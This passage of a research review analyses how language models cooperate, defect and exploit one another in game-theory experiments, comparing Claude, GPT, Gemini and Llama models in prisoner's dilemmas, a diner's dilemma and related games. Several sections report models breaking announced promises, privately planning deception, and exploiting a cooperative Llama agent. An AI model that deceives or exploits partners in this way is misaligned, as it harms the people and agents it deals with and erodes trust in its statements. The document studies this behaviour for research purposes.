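| Unnamed, with each payoff doubled plus one | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Actions called Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

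The original prompt included a sentence identifying mutual defection as the Nash equilibrium, which might have explained why Llama-8B defected. Removing that sentence made almost no difference. Replacing the labels "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square" ended the steady cooperation of all three larger models, although the dilemma was unchanged.

Changing the payoff values had little effect on the larger models. This may not hold in other settings, since *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* found that the size of the payoffs affects how much language models cooperate.

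Llama-8B's defection is just as fragile. It defected when the prompt named the game, cooperated about half the time when the name was removed, and cooperated in every round when the payoffs were also rescaled. Its cooperation rates for the unnamed task and for Circle and Square varied widely between runs, but on average it cooperated more than any of the larger models under the neutral labels. The small model therefore defects while the large ones cooperate under only one of the prompts. With the unnamed task and rescaled payoffs, all four models cooperate with their copies, so the collapse might not have occurred. This is a guess, because Lekeas and Stamatopoulos ran these variations only in own-copy play.

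They also generated six social dilemmas with random payoffs and neutral labels. The larger models cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time. Llama-8B mostly defected too, but in one of the six it cooperated in 95% of rounds, while Qwen-72B never cooperated in that game. If the two had been paired in it, with Llama-8B as player A and both cooperating at the same rates as before, Llama-8B would have earned about 4 points per round, less than the 5 it could have guaranteed itself, and Qwen-72B would have earned about 8. That would be exploitation in the strict sense, but with the larger model exploiting the smaller one, the reverse of the named game. It is unknown whether Llama-8B would keep cooperating against a partner that defects.

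*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a safety benchmark built on game theory, supports the general point with different models. When given 490 prisoner's dilemmas as bare payoffs with no story, the vast majority of models defected. Adding explicit payoffs to realistic scenarios raised the share of equilibrium choices in the prisoner's dilemma and the related game of chicken by 7.7 percentage points across 14 models.

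### Is it the size?

Llama-8B was the only model below 32 billion parameters, so its unusual behavior may have causes other than its size. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call the link with scale only suggestive.

The researchers' look inside the models gives a reason for doubt. They used a logit lens, which converts the activity at each layer of a network into a provisional prediction of the next word. Counting only the two action words, they found that Llama-8B's probability of cooperating rose to 0.95 near the end of the network, then fell to 0.39 at the final layer. In the base version of the model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, the tendency to cooperate was stronger and the final layer did not reverse it. Both versions are the same size, so if this holds in actual play, Llama-8B's defection comes from its later training. The researchers also raised Llama-8B's probability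 of cooperating from 0 to 0.93 by adjusting a single component of its activity at one layer.

These readings may not reliably predict behavior, however. They came from prompts that asked for a chain of thought but lacked the chat format used in the matches. The lens gave Llama-70B a final probability of 0.82 for cooperating, but in real chain-of-thought matches the model defected against its copy almost every time. This contradicts the paper's claim that the final readings rank the models in the same order as their play.

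The forum post *LLMs play prisoner's Dilemma* describes a hobby project that ran a round-robin of over 100 language models, many of them small, with about 10,000 games of repeated prisoner's dilemma. The post reports that smaller models defect more and that, within a series of models, defection declines as the parameter count grows. Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of Llama-8B, almost always defected and won more than 60% of its games.

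Comparing models within a series holds the developer roughly constant, an advantage over the four-model experiment. But 100 models make 4,950 pairs, so each pair met only about twice. The ranking is also based on wins, and a model can win only by defecting on a partner that cooperates, so a high rank is weak evidence of how many points the pair lost between them. Even so, frequent defection did not guarantee a high rank. The correlation between a model's defection rate and its win rate was below 0.5, and GLM-4.5, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, reached the top 15 while mostly cooperating, often by persuading its opponent to accept a draw.

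## Twenty-five models against themselves and against each other

Affonso's experiment is better suited to comparing unequal models than the hobby round-robin. It has fewer models and more matches between them. It also tracks how each model responds to its partner's last move, which helps distinguish a model that defects against everyone from one that defects only against defectors.

The 25 models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, played 38 games in 51,906 matches. Affonso classes ten of the games as cooperation games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. Most games last ten rounds, and the prompt gives that number at the start. The models choose between neutral letters, such as J and F, so the word "cooperate" can't prompt them to cooperate. In the four-model experiment by Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, neutral labels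 ended the larger models' steady cooperation.

The experiment has two parts. In one, 16 mostly inexpensive models played each other, copies of themselves and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, with five matches planned for each combination of game and partner. In the other, nine frontier models played only the fixed strategies, once per combination. No frontier model played another language model, so the experiment gives no direct evidence of how Claude Opus, for example, would treat Claude Haiku.

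The paper is a preprint by a single author, and some of its numbers are inconsistent. Affonso reports 54,560 matches in the first part alone, more than in the whole dataset. (The counts for individual models imply 47,969.) He also writes that GPT-5 Mini defects 33 times more often than GPT-4o Mini, but the cooperation rates in the supplement imply that it defects less than twice as often. The detailed tables seem more reliable than the text, so the figures below come from them wherever possible.

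### Developer, tier and generation

Average cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives simple averages of the published rates for the three developers with the most models, separately for each of the two parts of the experiment.

| Developer | Cheaper models, all kinds of partner | Frontier models, fixed strategies only |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% (2 models) | 70% (4 models) |
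| Google | 30% (4 models) | 46% (2 models) |
| OpenAI | 22% (5 models) | 42% (3 models) |

Anthropic's models cooperate most in both columns. Affonso calls the developer the dominant predictor of cooperation, but models from the same developer also differ very widely. OpenAI's range from 1.5% to 53.7%. By a simple calculation from the published rates, the developer accounts for a little over a third of the variance in cooperation across the 20 models in the table.

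Some of that variation follows the product tier. The two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% and 39.8% of the time, while the larger Claude models all fell between 69.0% and 71.5%. This gap may overstate the effect of capability, because the two groups faced different partners. Claude Opus 4.6's partners cooperated in 72% of the rounds it could respond to, while Haiku's did so in only 50%, because many of them were other language models that defected.

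The published response rates allow a rough correction for differences in how partners behaved. After the first round, Opus cooperated about 68% of the time and Haiku about 37%. If Haiku's partners had cooperated as often as Opus's did, and Haiku had responded to them at its usual rates, it would have cooperated about 51% of the time, shrinking the gap from 31 points to 17. This correction may be too large, because some of the partners' defections were presumably responses to Haiku's own.

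OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series shows the same pattern with less distortion. The full model cooperated after 72.2% of its partner's cooperative moves, the Mini after 62.9% and the Nano after 35.0%. Within these two families, the more capable models seem to cooperate more.

The pattern doesn't hold across generations. The cooperation rate of Google's Flash line rose from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% with 2.5 and 56.8% with 3. Over roughly the same period, the rate for OpenAI's Mini line fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o to 38.5% with GPT-4.1 and 6.3% with GPT-5. Both lines became more capable, so capability can't explain why one rose while the other fell. Some later models also depart from these trends. Cooperation fell from 56.2% with Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and rose from 23.0% with GPT-5.3 to 48.4% with GPT-5.4.

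Extra reasoning made little difference to average cooperation. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 0.5 and 2 points less, respectively, with their thinking modes on. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated 5.6 points more than DeepSeek V3. The thinking versions scored higher in games that reward anticipating the other player, so they were reasoning more deeply about the games without becoming more selfish.

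Affonso attributes models' strategic competence to similar training text, and their willingness to cooperate to each developer's later training. Performance in the coordination games varied far less between models than cooperation did, which fits this account. But developers do not disclose enough about their training to test the explanation, and they differ in many ways besides this later training.

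The averages for the cheaper models may also not be comparable with one another. Every model should have played the same number of matches in a complete round-robin, but the counts range from 1,529 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash to 4,532 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Sorted from largest to smallest, the counts drop by an average of 200 from one model to the next, which is close to the 190 matches in one pairing (38 games, five times each). It therefore looks as though each cross-model match counts toward only one of its two players. In that case, Qwen's 49.4% would come almost entirely from matches against its own copies and fixed strategies, and comparing it with Gemini's 8.3% would not be fair.

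### Reciprocation and forgiveness

Average cooperation depends on the partner, so Affonso also calculates two conditional rates. Reciprocation is how often a model cooperates after its partner cooperated, and forgiveness is how often it cooperates after its partner defected. Both rates pool all the partners and cooperation games a model faced.

The rates sort most of the models into a few types:

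- Strict reciprocators usually return cooperation and rarely forgive. All the Claude models belong here, as does GPT-5.4.
- Grudge-holders return cooperation and almost never forgive. These are the Gemini 3 models, including 3.1 Pro.
- Unconditional defectors rarely cooperate whatever the partner does. GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash fall into this group.
- Meta's Llama 3.3 70B is the only anti-reciprocator, a model that cooperates more after a defection than after cooperation.

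Most of the rest, including GPT-4o Mini and both DeepSeek models, respond to their partners in the usual direction but less sharply.

These rates can be converted into payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a partner that always cooperates earns 3 when the model cooperates and 0 when the model defects, so the partner's average payoff is three times the model's reciprocation rate. That average falls below the guaranteed payoff of 1 when the reciprocation rate is below one third. Against a partner that always defects, the model earns 1 when it defects and 0 when it cooperates. Each percentage point of forgiveness lowers the model's payoff by 0.01 points per round and raises the partner's by 0.04.

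| Model | Reciprocation | Forgiveness | An always-cooperating partner would earn | The model would earn against constant defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 2.78 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 2.51 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 5.1% | 2.06 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% | 2.02 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.3 | 34.0% | 1.8% | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | 0.43 | 0.78 |
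| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% | 0.32 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.06 | 0.99 |

The payoffs are illustrative, since they apply pooled rates to one game and ignore the opening round, but they suggest that the most capable models are not the most likely to exploit a naive partner. Four of the 25 models fall below the one-third line, and none of these four (the three unconditional defectors and Llama 3.3 70B) is a frontier model.

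Matches against a fixed strategy of constant cooperation tested this more directly. The larger Claude models cooperated with it 100% of the time in the standard prisoner's dilemma, although defecting in any round would have earned them 2 extra points without retaliation. In the early rounds they could not have known that it wouldn't retaliate, because constant cooperation and tit-for-tat look identical until the other player defects. But neither strategy could have retaliated against a defection in the last round.

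GPT-4o Mini is open to exploitation because it forgives defection. GPT-5 Mini, a more capable model from the same developer, defects about 94% of the time. If it defected in every round against GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4o Mini would average 0.82 and GPT-5 Mini 1.73. That would be mild exploitation of the weaker model, similar to what happened to GPT-4o among newer models in the one-shot games of Tewolde and colleagues. GPT-5 Mini wouldn't need any insight into its partner to get this result, because it defects against nearly everyone and GPT-4o Mini keeps offering cooperation.

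The data do not fully support the name "grudge-holder". Affonso likens these models to grim trigger, but tit-for-tat also has a forgiveness rate of zero. The two strategies differ only when a partner defects and later returns to cooperation, and these two rates do not isolate that case. 404 Media's *Gemini is strict and punitive while ChatGPT is catastrophically cooperative, researchers say* provides some independent evidence of harshness in earlier Gemini models. It describes a study in which they were less likely than OpenAI's models to forgive a betrayal and more likely to take advantage of a cooperative partner.

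Llama 3.3 70B's strange pattern may be an artifact of Affonso's experiment. *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model by describing each possible result of the previous round and asking for its next move, 50 times per result. Llama cooperated every time after mutual cooperation, 49 times out of 50 after it had defected on a cooperator, and 13 times out of 50 after a partner had defected on it. This is a generous version of tit-for-tat and almost the reverse of what Affonso found.

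Both experiments used neutral labels, but Pal and colleagues chose settings that make the models' answers more predictable. Affonso also reshuffled the options each round, so the letter that meant cooperation in one round could mean defection in the next, according to the supplement. A model that lost track of the letters would show little reciprocity even if it was disposed to return cooperation. The Claude and Gemini 3 models evidently handled the reshuffling, so confusion over the letters can't explain all the results, but some of the apparent differences in disposition may be differences in the ability to follow the game.

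### Own copies and other models

Most of the 16 models in the round-robin cooperated with other models about as often as with their own copies, or less often. Affonso describes the own-copy rate as an upper bound for most of them, though a few cooperated more with other models. Cooperation by cooperative models fell the most when they met defectors, as one would expect if they were cooperating conditionally.

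The own-copy benchmark therefore probably overstates how well a cooperative model will do in a mixed group. Two copies of a reciprocator start with similar strategies and can reward each other for cooperating, but three of the possible partners in the round-robin were models that hardly ever cooperate.

Affonso attributes the drop to the partner's cooperation, not its capability, and the response rates suggest that capability alone would be a poor guide. Here is how often Claude Haiku 4.5 would cooperate in the next round with four possible partners, if each cooperated at its average rate:

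| Haiku's partner | Partner's average cooperation | Haiku's expected cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57% | 41% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50% | 37% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6% | 9% |

Pooled rates, rather than observed matches, suggest that Haiku would cooperate much more with the stronger Google model than with the weaker one, but much less with the stronger OpenAI model than with the weaker one. A partner's capability could therefore appear to raise or lower cooperation depending on which model family a researcher studied.

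The models in Affonso's matches had no obvious way to recognize a copy. They were told only that they would play with "the same player" throughout. Long and Teplica (2025) studied the effect of identifying the partner in the prompt in *The AI in the Mirror*. They paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3-235B, in a two-player public goods game. In each of 20 rounds, the players received 10 points and chose how many to contribute. The total was multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally, so a player got back only 0.8 points for each point it contributed.

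Some prompts described the partner as another AI agent, and others falsely described it as the same model. When both versions also included an instruction to prioritize one's own payoff, GPT-4o contributed 3.0 points more per round if the partner was described as the same model, and Claude Sonnet 4 contributed 3.3 more. When the instruction was to prioritize collective welfare, that description lowered GPT-4o's contribution by 2.3 points and Sonnet's by 0.4.

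The second result is hard to interpret, and the effect was also fragile. When Long and Teplica repeated the games with reworded prompts, no reminders of the rules and no request to reason before contributing, the increases under the selfish prompts shrank to 0.1 for GPT-4o and 0.5 for Sonnet.

A model has good reason to cooperate with a copy if it expects the copy to reason its way to the same choice. The same reason applies to a stranger it expects to choose alike. Za, Panos and Čuhel tested this in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, using seven frontier models and over 200,000 decisions. They found that models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices matched their own as with a copy whose choices did. If that holds generally, a stronger model would give a weaker one from the same family special treatment only to the extent that it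 expected the weaker model to choose alike.

Mixed pairs could also do worse without any defection, because two models may coordinate poorly even when they share a goal. The card game Hanabi is a useful comparison because its players share one score, up to 25 points, and have no conflict of interest. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own and depends on limited hints from the others.

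*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams made up only of xAI's Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 points and those made up only of OpenAI's o4-mini averaged 11.3. The researchers also placed one Grok-3-mini in teams otherwise made up of o4-mini. Averaged across teams of two to five players, these mixed teams scored between the two uniform ones. In teams of five, where Grok-3-mini took only a fifth of the turns, the score rose by about 1.7 points.

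Earlier Hanabi programs trained by reinforcement learning often developed private conventions with their own copies and did much worse with unfamiliar partners, whereas the language models could apparently work together without such training. Ramesh and colleagues call the evidence preliminary because it covers one pair of models in one version of the game, in which the models had to keep track of past hints themselves. When the game software supplied the deductions from those hints, o4-mini scored about 3.7 points higher and Grok-3-mini about 2.1 points higher, so Grok-3-mini stayed ahead by a smaller margin.

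Hanabi players share a score, so the stronger player can gain only by helping the team. The Hanabi results give no evidence that a difference in skill alone harms a pair of language models, so the losses in the social dilemmas probably come more from the conflict of interest and how each model responds to it.

### The last round

Models that look equally cooperative for nine rounds can behave very differently in the tenth. The table shows how often seven of the nine frontier models cooperated in three of the ten rounds, averaged over each model's cooperation games.

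| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% |

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 are nearly indistinguishable in round nine. In round ten, Gemini defects in all 61 of its matches, while Opus continues as before, cooperating in 41 of 72. The difference is too large to be chance, even with one match per combination.

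Gemini 3 Pro's defection in the last round also lowers its reciprocation rate, which was published as 77.5%. One in nine of its opportunities to reciprocate came in that round, and it never reciprocated then. Leaving the round out would raise the rate to roughly 87%, close to the Claude models' rates, if its partners cooperated about equally often throughout.

The two models never played each other, but their pooled rates suggest what one last round might transfer. At those rates, Gemini always defects and Opus cooperates 56.9% of the time. Gemini earns 5 points and Opus earns 0 if Opus cooperates, and each earns 1 if it defects. The expected payoffs would be 3.28 points for Gemini and 0.43 for Opus. Compared with mutual cooperation, Gemini gains 0.28 and Opus loses 2.57, so Gemini does not receive most of what Opus loses.

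Opus falls below its guaranteed payoff in that single round, but its average over the match stays well above it. If both models had cooperated for the first nine rounds, Gemini would average 3.03 and Opus 2.74. Opus might well be more likely than usual to cooperate after those nine rounds, but even if it were certain to, the averages would be 3.2 and 2.7, the same as when a player with perfect foresight meets tit-for-tat. By the definitions used here, this is an unequal share.

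Gemini and Opus are frontier models from about the same period, and neither is clearly more capable. The advantage would come from a difference in disposition, since Gemini treats the last round as special and Opus doesn't.

Pal and colleagues observed last-round defection in actual matches between language models. They had GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B play each other and copies of themselves. When told the game would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated in every round. When told it would last exactly ten, GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth in every game it played, while the other four models never defected.

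If these games used the payoffs from their first experiment (again 5, 3, 1 and 0), the averages per round would be as follows:

| Pairing | GPT-5 earns | The other model earns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 against its own copy | 2.8 | – |
| Another model against its own copy | – | 3.0 |
| GPT-5 against another model | 3.2 | 2.7 |

GPT-5 finishes 0.4 above its own-copy benchmark, and its partner finishes 0.3 below. GPT-5 is the most capable of the five, so here a stronger model does take payoff from weaker ones. But it also defected in the last round against its own copy, so it was not singling out weaker partners. It gained from them because, unlike its copy, they didn't defect in that round.

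There are two ways to read the other models' last-round cooperation. Affonso suggests that the larger Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, as a result of Anthropic's training. As evidence, the paper cites the reasoning the models write before they choose, in which Claude Opus 4.6 used the word "fairness" 4.7 times per thousand words, compared with 1.4 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.2 for GPT-5 Nano. Pal and colleagues treat the same behavior as a failure to notice a safe gain, since defecting in the last round gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does.

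The vocabulary is weak evidence, because a model can write about fairness without that being the reason for its choice. Claude's cooperation is also strongly conditional. Opus 4.6 almost never cooperates with a partner that has just defected, so if it values cooperation for its own sake, it does so only with partners that reciprocate. A model that applied a rule like tit-for-tat without thinking about the end of the game would produce much the same numbers. The near-universal defection of recent models in one-shot games fits that explanation somewhat better, though those experiments used different prompts.

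People usually behave more like Gemini, and Affonso reports that only 10 to 20% of them cooperate in the final round. Some earlier Gemini models also responded to how long a game was likely to last. The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints* describes matches with a 75% chance of ending after each round, in which Gemini cooperated only 2.2% of the time while OpenAI's model continued to cooperate. With the standard payoffs, future rounds in such matches are too unlikely to deter a selfish player from defecting. But neither developer's models behave this way consistently, since Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated to the end in the ten-round games and GPT-5 did not.

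Instructions can override all of these tendencies. Affonso used no system prompt and did not run the planned variations in goals and personality at scale, so the rates describe default behavior. When Pal and colleagues added a sentence to tell the models to maximize their own points, three of the five (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro) switched to defecting almost all the time. When they instead told the models to exploit the other agent as much as possible, all five switched.

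## Llama 4 among GPT and Claude agents in a bill-splitting game

Affonso's response rates suggested that a model that keeps offering cooperation to defectors would fall below its guaranteed payoff, but in the matches described so far, a weaker model fell only slightly below it. Jerick Shi and four colleagues found a much larger loss in *When Agents Lie*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. In their experiment, a single Llama-4-Maverick agent shared restaurant bills with four copies of GPT-5.2 or four of Claude Opus 4.6, and would have done far better by defecting every time.

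Llama is the weaker model here by age and price. It is the oldest of the three, and the researchers paid $0.60 per million output tokens for it, compared with $14 for GPT and $25 for Claude.

### Splitting the bill

In the diner's dilemma, five diners agree to split the bill equally. Each then orders a cheap or an expensive dish without knowing what the others will order. The expensive dish is worth 10 to the diner and costs 8, while the cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. A diner's payoff is the value of its own dish minus a fifth of the total bill.

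Switching from the cheap dish to the expensive one adds 6 to the bill, but the diner who switches pays only 1.2 of that and gets a dish worth 5 more. That diner gains 3.8, whatever the others order. Each of the other four loses 1.2, so the group as a whole loses 1.

| Diners who order expensive | Each of them earns | Each cheap diner earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3.0 |
| 1 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 0.6 |
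| 3 | 4.4 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 3.2 | −1.8 |
| 5 | 2.0 | – |

Ordering the cheap meal is the cooperative move. In the only Nash equilibrium, everyone orders the expensive meal and earns 2.00. A diner who orders the expensive meal is guaranteed at least that much, whatever the others order.

Each match had ten rounds. In each round, the agents first wrote private plans. They then announced their intended orders in turn, each seeing the earlier announcements, and placed their real orders in private. Afterwards they saw what everyone had ordered and earned, and rated each other's reliability from 1 to 5. Those ratings went into the next round's planning prompt.

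The announcements are non-binding and don't directly affect payoffs. Economists call such messages cheap talk, and *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), a study of language models in a conquest game, notes that they can change outcomes even among perfectly rational players.

### What a lone Llama loses

Five copies of Llama earned 2.99 each, so they almost always ordered the cheap dish. Five copies of GPT earned 2.00 each, as did five copies of Claude, because they practically always ordered the expensive dish. This is surprising for Claude Opus 4.6, which cooperated in the first round of every cooperation game Affonso gave it. The difference may be due to the rules of the diner's dilemma, which included an instruction to maximize the final payout. Pal and colleagues found that a similar instruction made Claude Sonnet 4 defect almost all the time.

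The table shows the results when one agent joined four copies of a different model. The order rates follow from the published payoffs because, in any round, a diner who orders the expensive meal earns exactly 5 more than one who orders the cheap meal, and each expensive order lowers the group's total payoff by 1.

| Group | Llama earns | Each GPT or Claude earns | Llama orders cheap | GPT or Claude orders cheap |
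|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Llama, announcing first, and four GPTs | 0.82 | 2.37 | 31% | 0% |
| One Llama, announcing last, and four GPTs | 0.23 | 2.68 | 58% | 9% |
| One Llama, announcing first, and four Claudes | 0.02 | 2.62 | 52% | 0% |
| One Llama, announcing last, and four Claudes | −0.10 | 2.67 | 56% | under 1% |
| One GPT, announcing first, and four Llamas | 2.60 | 4.15 | 97% | 66% |
| One GPT, announcing last, and four Llamas | 1.82 | 6.31 | 90% | 0% |
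| One Claude, announcing first, and four Llamas | 1.95 | 5.99 | 92% | 11% |
| One Claude, announcing last, and four Llamas | 1.98 | 5.54 | 83% | 12% |

When a lone Llama agent announces first, it earns less than its guaranteed payoff, by 1.18 points per round among GPT agents and 1.98 among Claude agents. This is a clear case of exploitation in the strict sense, and none of the theoretical accounts of unequal pairs predicts it.

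Llama's benchmark, its payoff when it plays with copies of itself, is 2.99. Relative to that, it loses 2.17 among the GPT agents and 2.97 among the Claude agents. The four GPT agents together gain 1.48 over their own benchmarks, and the four Claude agents gain 2.48, so roughly 70 to 80% of what Llama loses goes to its partners. In the prisoner's dilemma matches between Llama-8B and larger models, by contrast, the larger model lost about ten points for each point the smaller model gained.

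The GPT and Claude agents ordered expensive meals with Llama at the table, just as they do among their own copies, so in these groups, at least, the stronger models did not single out a weak partner. All of the transfer comes from Llama's cheap orders, each of which lowers Llama's score by 3.8 points and raises each of the others' by 1.2.

A lone GPT adapted to the other players in one case. When it announced first among four Llamas, it ordered the cheap option in about two thirds of the rounds, although it almost never did so when playing with copies of itself. When it announced last, it ordered the expensive option every time and earned 6.31.

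The Llamas in the majority lost much less than a lone Llama did. They earned around 2 points each, because most of the table was still ordering cheaply. One free rider lowers the payoff of each of four cooperators by 1.2 points, whereas a lone cooperator among four free riders earns −1.8 points.

Neither Claude nor GPT gained at the other's expense. When one Claude agent played with four GPT agents, all five earned exactly 2.00. Neither model cooperated, so there was no cooperation to exploit. The researchers report that both models began by promising cheap orders and were truthfully announcing expensive ones by the fourth round. That fits the groups with four Claude agents, but it can't be right for the groups with only one, where the GPT agents broke at least 66% of their announcements over the ten rounds. Payoffs were the same in both kinds of group, so honest announcements did not increase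 cooperation.

### Did Llama believe the promises?

*When Agents Lie* attributes the result to a "mismatch of communication protocols", meaning that the models interpret announcements differently. Llama acts as if an announcement were a commitment, so it orders something cheap when the others say they will. GPT and Claude treat announcements as non-binding and order something expensive regardless.

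However, Llama's belief in its partners' promises can't alone explain its loss, because ordering expensive gains 3.8 points even if all four partners keep their promise to order cheap. Llama must also be disposed to cooperate when others promise to.

The published rates allow a rougher check on whether Llama responds to promises at all. GPT and Claude ordered expensive in practically every round when Llama announced first, so any announcement they broke must have been a promise to order cheap. GPT broke 79% of its announcements and Claude only 14%. The researchers also report how often Llama's order matched a partner's announcement, 52% of the time with GPT and 55% with Claude. Together these figures give the following estimates:

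| | Among four GPTs | Among four Claudes |
|---|---|---|
| Partner announces cheap | 79% | 14% |
| Llama orders cheap after that announcement | about 39% | about 75% |
| Llama orders cheap after an announcement of expensive | almost never | about 48% |

The GPT column fits the proposed mechanism well. Llama ordered cheap only when GPT had promised to, and GPT's promises were false.

False promises explain the Claude column much less well, though Llama lost the most there. Claude truthfully announced an expensive order about 86% of the time, and Llama still ordered cheap in about half of those cases. Even if Llama had ordered cheap after every false promise, that would account for only 14 of the 52 percentage points. The higher rate after a promise, 75%, may also partly reflect timing. When playing copies of itself, Claude made false promises in every first-round announcement and far fewer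 afterwards, so much of the 75% could reflect how Llama plays opening rounds.

Llama's play with its own copies suggests another explanation. In those games it broke 98.4% of its announcements, typically by announcing expensive and then ordering cheap. A group that took announcements as commitments would not behave like this. Llama seems to order cheap out of habit, whether or not it hears a promise. The habit is worth 2.99 a round among copies that share it but lowers Llama's payoff among partners that don't.

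The reliability ratings are also evidence against the idea that Llama simply trusted the other agents. Its average rating of the GPT agents stayed between 1.2 and 1.8, on a scale where 1 means that a player will definitely defect or lie. It responded to their promises with cheap orders while describing them as liars. Its ratings of Claude rose from about 2 to more than 3, presumably because Claude reliably did what it announced, at Llama's expense.

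Llama earned less when it announced last. Although it had heard the other four announcements first, its cheap orders among GPT agents rose from 31% to 58% of rounds, and its payoff fell from 0.82 to 0.23. The researchers argue that more information does harm if Llama misreads it, which fits the GPT case. Among Claude agents, its payoff fell by only 0.12, which could be noise with 20 matches per arrangement.

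According to the researchers, the gap appeared in the first round and did not close over ten rounds. They give round-by-round payoffs only for groups of a single model, so the size of the first-round gap is hard to check. The design may have made learning difficult, because the planning prompt, as printed, includes Llama's earlier ratings of the other players and its comments on them, but not what anyone earned. Llama saw the payoffs after each round, but it may have begun the next one without a record of what it had lost by ordering cheaply.

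In one result the pattern is reversed, and the researchers don't explain why. In a group of two Llama and three GPT agents, the Llamas earned 4.38 each and the GPT agents earned 1.53. These payoffs imply that GPT ordered the cheap meal 90% of the time and Llama only a third of the time, which would make sense if someone had swapped the names. The paper's other results for groups with two minority agents contain similar reversals. In El Farol, the game about a crowded bar, a lone GPT agent went against its announcements about 40% of the time, and the Llamas around it did so 98% of the time. With two GPT agents, the figures are 93% for GPT and 43% for Llama. A labeling error seems likely enough that the results for two-agent minorities deserve little weight.

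### Private plans and intent

The researchers also asked whether the agents planned to break their announcements. When GPT played the diner's dilemma with copies of itself, it broke 96.7% of its announcements, and in nearly every case its private plan already contained a different order from the one it then announced. The researchers call this premeditation, but note that the plans are generated text and may not reflect the process that produced the choice.

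The prompt encourages such plans. It asks each agent what it intends to do, promising that nobody else will see the answer, and separately asks what it will say in public. In a follow-up, *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues removed these questions. GPT-5.4 agents gathered resources in a simulated settlement and talked freely, with no mention of deception or strategy. Even when agents shared a goal, 28.65% of messages were deceptive, but impulsive rounds outnumbered premeditated ones by more than four to one. When agents competed, premeditated rounds outnumbered impulsive ones by about four to one, and most of the plans were to withhold information. A high premeditation rate is therefore partly a result of the protocol.

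Intent is also hard to infer from the reasons models give in one-shot games. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), a companion study by Shi and two of the same colleagues, the experimenters assigned the announcements and let the models decide whether to keep them. GPT-5 nano announced a catch of one fish, took five, and did not mention the announcement in its reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went back on an announcement of zero and noted that nothing in the rules enforced it. For *The Structure of Deception* (2026), a master's thesis that includes this work, Shi used another model to score 20,428 broken announcements for awareness. For most models, the majority of their broken announcements showed no sign that the model recognized it was breaking its word.

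### A gap without a victim

*When Agents Lie* describes the payoff gaps outside the diner's dilemma as modest, at most 0.45 in the public goods game and below 0.40 in three others. But its tables show larger gaps, up to 1.85 when the agents fish from a shared lake and up to 8.51 in El Farol.

The El Farol gap involves no exploitation, though, because Claude takes an opportunity that Llama leaves unused. An agent that goes to the bar earns 10 if at most two of the five go and loses 5 otherwise, while an agent that stays home gets 0. Llama nearly always stays home, so a lone Claude among four Llamas had the bar largely to itself and averaged 8.55. The Llamas averaged 0.04, about what they earn when all five agents are Llamas.

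In the similar fishing game, each agent takes up to five fish, and everyone gets nothing if the total exceeds 15. Five Llamas caught about two each, for a total well below 15. A lone GPT that announced last averaged 3.83, and the Llamas' average fell only from 2.05 to 1.98.

In the public goods game, a lone Llama that announced first earned 0.23 less than the other agents when they were GPT and 0.36 less when they were Claude. It finished with about 4.9 in both cases, just below its guaranteed 5. But a lone GPT among Claude agents outearned them by up to 0.39, so a gap of this size can occur without a weak model. The 0.45 gap comes from groups of two Llamas and three GPT agents, where Llama earned more according to the published figures.

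Large transfers from Llama thus appear only in the diner's dilemma, where cooperating hands payoff directly to whoever defects.

### Weaker, or trained differently

With only one weaker model, the experiment can't separate Llama's capability from the way Meta trained it. Shi's one-shot results cover nine models and give some idea of how each matters. They show how often a model broke an assigned announcement for its own gain at the group's expense, in situations where it could:

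| Model | Selfish deviation |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% |
| GPT-5 mini | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54% |
| Qwen3-235B | 52% |
| GPT-5 nano | 44% |
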